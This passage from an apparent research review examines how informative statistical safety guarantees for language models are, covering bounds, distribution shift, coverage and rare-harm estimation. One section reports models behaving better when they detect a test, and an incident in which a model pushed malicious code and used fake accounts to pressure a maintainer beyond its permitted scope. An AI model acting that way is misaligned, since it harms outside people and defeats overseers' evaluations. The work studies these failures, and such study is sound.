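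A fresh test set would work better if one is available. Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalty for description length disappears when the labelled problems were not used to choose the model. With 4,096 new problems and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points for either the teacher or the student. The bound from Zhu and colleagues is mainly useful when all the labelled problems were used for training.

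New problems can also come from a different distribution, which the original bound doesn't cover. The theory excludes tools whose behaviour changes between training and use, such as live web services.

These results depend on a reward that a program can check, and no such program exists for most kinds of harm. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the scale has a known range and a fixed zero, and the average is the accuracy. In HC-RLHF, by contrast, an arbitrary constant can decide whether a model passes. Checking also takes little enough compute that a program can score 64 answers to each of 4,096 problems. The program can still be wrong. For example, Zhu and colleagues count a database query as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query, which a faulty query may do by coincidence. But anyone can inspect such a rule, and it doesn't change when a policy moves away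 from its training data.

### Models that behave differently when tested

All these certificates assume that the policy behaves in use as it did in the test. Mathematically, this is part of the assumption that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption is false if the policy responds to something that reveals the test prompts are a test, even when their topics and wording match those of real prompts perfectly.

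A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that invites cheating. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If a developer had run 4,000 independent tests with that line and observed a 7% rate, Hoeffding's inequality would certify a rate below 9% with 95% confidence, but only for cases that include the line. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the line because it seemed the most telling one.

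More evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, acted against real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the test had internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and that the model exceeded its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs.

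In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

If the 100 scenarios were independent draws from the situations a model will meet, zero failures would certify a failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence. For Opus 5.5, the main doubt is whether the model was behaving normally during the test. Mythos 5 considered that the task might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing the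 test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

The zero for GPT-5.5 has a different weakness. When the model stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might well attack in an environment where attacking is easier.

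Awareness can also bias a test in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes the results are fake may attack more often than it would in real use, so the 32% could be too high.

A test of a model's answers also doesn't certify its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every run. Even when its notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. HC-RLHF's test scores single responses to prompts, so a model with this inconsistency could pass it easily.

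Editing one model's reasoning isolates the effect of test awareness, whereas differences between models could have many causes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that used this method. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed a model's remarks about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into other transcripts. OpenAI also states that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

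A certificate can allow for test awareness. If awareness changes the model's behaviour in at most a share $\kappa$ of test runs, the harm rate without awareness is at most $\kappa$ higher than the certified rate. But $\kappa$ may be large. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which signs of test awareness inside the network were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

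Suppose an audit like this found harm in 1% of transcripts, and awareness of the test suppressed all harm in the affected 43% but had no effect on the rest. If the affected transcripts were otherwise typical, the rate without awareness would be about 1.8%. But if the model recognized the test mainly in situations where it would otherwise have done harm, the rate could be as high as 44%. According to cheema, Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer. A larger audit of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty around the 1% but wouldn't narrow the gap between these estimates.

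## Evidence that would make a guarantee informative

A reader can check a new guarantee's assumptions one at a time. Some checks need only the paper and a calculator, while others need new data from people. It helps to decide before each check which result would count against the guarantee, because almost any number can look reassuring afterwards.

### Numbers in the bound

The quickest check is to compute a paper's bound using the response length, number of examples, reward range, and training radius or divergence from its own experiments. The reader can then see whether the result is vacuous, and whether it is more informative than the untrained model's score or a plain held-out test. To their credit, Li and colleagues published this calculation for Trust Region Masking, although it shows that even their best bound is vacuous.

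Many theorems leave a constant unspecified. The reader can set it to 1 and check whether the bound is still vacuous. The reader can also solve for the number of examples needed to make the bound informative. If that takes 29 billion preference pairs, as in the earlier coverage example with 1,000 tokens, collecting enough data isn't realistic.

### The distance to real users

Choosing a radius means assuming that future users lie within that distance of the training data. If the radius is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover them, and if it is too large, the guarantee becomes very conservative. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) adds that existing DRO bounds cover either no shift at all or the worst case within the radius, neither of which is the population the model will actually serve.

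To check the claim, a developer can measure the distance to a second population in the theorem's metric. For label flips, this means asking two groups to judge the same pairs of responses. The average absolute difference between their preference rates is the smallest share of labels that would have to flip to make one group's rates match the other's. If that share is 0.1, a guarantee with a radius of 0.01 does not cover the second group.

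Sampling noise inflates this measurement. If two groups have identical, evenly divided opinions and ten people from each group judge every pair, the measured distance will still be about 0.18. Splitting one group at random and measuring the distance between its halves shows how much of the figure is noise. More votes reduce the noise, but not bias in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) models raters whose temporary state shifts their preferences. If half the labels come from such raters and the shift is 10 points, the recorded rate is off by 5 points.

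Large surveys show that groups of users differ, but they measure the differences in other units. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

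A shift in ranks can't be converted into a radius, because closely matched models can swap places after a tiny change in preferences. The participants also chose their own topics, so differences between groups reflect both what people ask about and what they prefer. The 28 models form 378 pairs, and each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, or five to seven per pair if spread evenly, which is too few to estimate a distance pair by pair.

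Not every study finds large differences. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people chose responses with safety mitigations 66.8% of the time, and location, language and experience had no statistically significant effect on their choices. The prompts were adversarial, and people may agree more easily on those than on questions of taste or values.

A harder problem is that a second population may want answers that the training data don't contain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using responses written to express different values, and tested 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, 59% of people held values that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than those any of the models expressed. On average, four sampled responses included a traditional one only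 15% of the time. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. A KL or chi-squared ball around the data can't add the responses that are still missing.

The measurement is easier for answers on an ordered scale. *APPA* (2026) uses the first-order Wasserstein distance between a model's distribution of survey answers and a group's, divided by the length of the scale. On a five-point scale, moving half the answers by one step gives a distance of 0.125. In that paper, a model predicted the group's answers, so a developer would want to replace them with real ones.

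### How much of the old data still counts

The effective sample size turns the density ratios $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ behind the coverage coefficients into a number that is easier to interpret:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} .$$

The effective sample size estimates how many responses from the trained policy would be as informative as the $n$ old ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 choices between synonyms, the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000, so 10,000 old responses are about as informative as half a new one. The sample formula never goes below 1, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes, so a value near 1 means that the old responses carry almost no usable information about the trained policy.

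Medical research provides clear examples because researchers often have to judge a treatment policy from old records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), 500 patient records had an effective sample size of 1.0 for a baseline that chose treatments at random, with one record carrying 99% of the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which doesn't involve a language model, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for 44,894 stroke patients. That is 0.21% of the patients, and a common rule of thumb is at least 10%.

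A low value of $n_{\mathrm{eff}}/n$ is strong evidence against a coverage assumption, but a high value is weaker evidence for it, because a sample can miss the responses with the largest ratios. Computing $n_{\mathrm{eff}}/n$ at several sample sizes helps, because if it keeps falling as the sample grows, the estimate hasn't settled.

For some policies the ratio follows from how they work. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use the fact that the density ratio of best-of-$N$ sampling depends only on a response's rank. If a share $F$ of the reference policy's responses score lower, and no single response is common, the ratio is $N F^{N-1}$. Averaging its square gives

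$$1+\chi^2=\int_0^1 N^2F^{2N-2}\,dF=\frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

An old sample of 10,000 responses has an effective size of about 1,200 at $N=16$ and 78 at $N=256$, regardless of response length. The 10% rule allows $N$ up to 19. A developer who needs a coverage guarantee could reasonably prefer best-of-$N$ to further training for this reason alone.

### New labels on the policy's own outputs

If a theorem bounds a learned reward, the developer still has to check whether that reward tracks quality on the trained policy's responses. The direct way is to collect new labels for some of those responses, from people or from a program that checks answers. If the new labels show quality falling while the certified score improves, that is evidence that the guarantee does not extend to quality.

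Schweisthal and colleagues used an open reward model to pick the best of $N$ answers from each of three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As $N$ grew, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell. After that peak, a guarantee about the score would have kept looking better while accuracy got worse.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 independent labels on a scale from 0 to 1 are enough for this check to give a 95% lower limit 0.03 below the measured average. A developer who uses the same labels to choose among 20 versions needs about 3,300, because the 5% chance of error must be shared across all 20. Schweisthal and colleagues also allow for selection in their rule for choosing $N$, which takes the $N$ with the highest lower limit on the improvement over the reference policy and keeps the reference policy if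 no limit is above zero. Their proof is for large samples, so the confidence level is approximate in practice.

The new labels should also come from the intended users. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on different datasets within the same broad category, such as harmlessness, and found that their performance dropped. The datasets differed in their prompts, responses and labelling rules, so the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. Changing one factor at a time, for example by having new raters label the old responses, would show which assumption failed.

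### Searching for a violation

A guarantee over an ambiguity set is false if the model does worse than the bound on any distribution in the set. For a KL or chi-squared ball, searching for such a distribution takes a short calculation on held-out data, because the worst-case weights have a known form. For balls that allow the data points themselves to change, someone has to look for harmful variants.

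In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that even a simple search can find large changes in harm. They had another language model produce 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, a rewrite raised the estimated chance that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would give a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. If the ground metric puts that rewrite at a distance of 0.1, harm changed by 2.8 per unit of distance, so a Wasserstein bound that assumes $L=0.5$ is wrong.

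To refute a bound on average harm, a searcher has to find more than a single bad prompt and show that a distribution inside the ball gives such prompts enough probability to break the bound. The searcher then has to confirm the failure rate on fresh samples, because the worst of 25 estimates tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the target model on the riskiest rewrites, and harmful answers appeared sooner.

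A search that finds no failures is weak support for a guarantee. The same Llama model complied with 1.6% of 313 requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimizer can also explore the wrong kind of input or stop too early. A paper that reports a failed search should therefore describe the search method and budget.

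### Whether the code solves the theorem's problem

Xu and colleagues say their analysis applies to any solver that can optimize the robust DPO loss, which leaves open whether their own approximations can. A developer can test this on a problem small enough to compute the exact worst case, by comparing that with the worst case the training code finds.

The gap can be large when the code computes the worst case only within each small batch, as Mandal and colleagues' code does. Suppose one example in 100 has a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and the total variation radius is 0.1. The worst case over the whole dataset is 0.11. With batches of 16, about 85% of batches contain no bad example and have a worst case of zero, so the average over batches is only 0.025. Training would therefore use a worst-case loss less than a quarter of the one in the theorem.

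Dong's survey helps with this check by separating optimization problems that a paper states directly from ones that Dong constructed to describe a paper's algorithm. He doesn't claim that the papers solved the problems he constructed. He puts robust DPO in the first group, which means only that Xu and colleagues wrote down the worst-case problem, not that their code solves it.

### The statistics of rare harm

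The most serious harms are usually rare, and it takes many tests to show that a rare failure is rare enough. If a model fails each test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it passes them all, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability is 5%, or about $3/n$. For 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about 0.03%.

That limit holds only for the distribution the tests came from. If deployment may differ by a KL divergence of 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is about 2.8%. More testing hardly helps, since lowering that rate to 1% would take about 18 million clean tests, and lowering it to 0.1% would take more than $10^{47}$. A KL ball is a poor choice for rare harm because a small divergence can make a rare failure much more likely.

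A limit on the density ratio makes the guarantee much more informative. If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can't grow more than tenfold, so 10,000 tests without a failure still limit it to 0.3%. A company can also check this assumption against its usage records.

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or 30 million if some prompts may become ten times as common. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At one failure per million messages, that would mean about 2,500 failures a day. If the judge used in testing misses half of all harmful answers, each of these limits on the failure rate doubles.

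### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Several recent methods try to estimate small failure rates without millions of tests. Angell and colleagues handle one prompt at a time. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from it, and correct for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

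where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as under the real model. The estimate is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000, and 500 samples contain about 250 harmful answers instead of probably none. On their benchmarks, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It can also miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

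Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu, Didier and colleagues, samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through a set of responses, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased even if the method copies the wrong responses. But an unbiased estimate can fall below the true rate, so it isn't an upper limit. An estimator that returns zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 0.001 in the other is unbiased for a rate of one in 100,000, and most developers who used it would see a zero. A learned score also usually defines what counts as harmful, so errors in that score carry over into the estimate.

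Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study such zeros for inputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search over input text often found no triggering input and returned zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the network's activations as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method was often more accurate, though it relies on a fitted model of the activations. They tested models with one, two and four layers and counted only single output tokens, so the results may not carry over to a full assistant. For a safety decision, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice.

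Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They measure each prompt's probability $p$ of eliciting the harmful behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest values of $-\log(-\log p)$. Under this fit, $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 1,000. Then $-\log p$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should elicit the behaviour about 2% of the time.

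In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of this probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because computing that is much faster than sampling. The method assumes that the tail has a particular shape, that ten values are enough to show it, and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to test next, but they don't come with a confidence level.

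Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk on unseen prompts, and their forecasts matched the results well. But they split the 7,725 rewrites at random, so nearly every original request probably had rewrites on both sides of the split. The test shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

### What a vacuous bound is good for

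Vacuous bounds have helped people design good algorithms. A bound shows which quantities the error might depend on, and an algorithm can control those even when the bound is far too large. According to Prinster and colleagues, a broad family of methods, including trust regions and KL penalties, goes back to the idea that a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two policies. Keeping that divergence small often keeps training stable, even when the penalty in the theorem is extremely large.

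This defence is sound but limited, because a smaller bound doesn't always mean a smaller error. Methods suggested by a theorem therefore still need to be tested in experiments. The bounds in the trust-region theorems depend on the largest divergence at any token. Li and colleagues prove that limiting the expected divergence over a response doesn't limit the largest one, because a context with probability $p$ and a divergence of 1 adds only $p$ to the expectation. Yet in the comparison by Mao and colleagues, masking by the largest divergence scored lowest on two of three models.

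Success in experiments doesn't turn a theorem with a vacuous bound into a safety guarantee. A hospital, for example, wants to know that dangerous advice stays below some rate. Prinster and colleagues note that users want to limit a risk, while most algorithms require them to set a limit on a divergence and work out by trial and error how it relates to the risk. A vacuous bound doesn't supply that relationship. A paper can fairly present the bound as the motivation for an algorithm, but calling it a safety guarantee suggests that it limits harm when it doesn't. The theorem isn't part of the evidence that a model is safe if that evidence would be just as strong without it.

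### What a paper should report

| Assumption | What to report | Result that counts against the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The bound is informative | Its value at the settings used, with all constants | No better than the trivial limit or a plain held-out test |
| Users lie within the radius | Distance to a second population in the theorem's metric, and between halves of one population | Distance above the radius after allowing for noise |
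| The data cover the policy | Effective sample size at several sample sizes, and the largest weight | A tiny share of the data, or a share that keeps falling |
| The certified score tracks quality | New human or program labels on the final policy's outputs | Labels get worse while the score improves |
| No distribution in the set breaks the bound | Search method, budget and worst case found | A violation confirmed on fresh samples |
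| The code solves the stated problem | Exact and computed worst cases on a small problem | A large gap between them |
| Serious harm is rare enough | Number of independent tests, the judge's miss rate and the shift allowed for | Upper limit above the tolerable rate |
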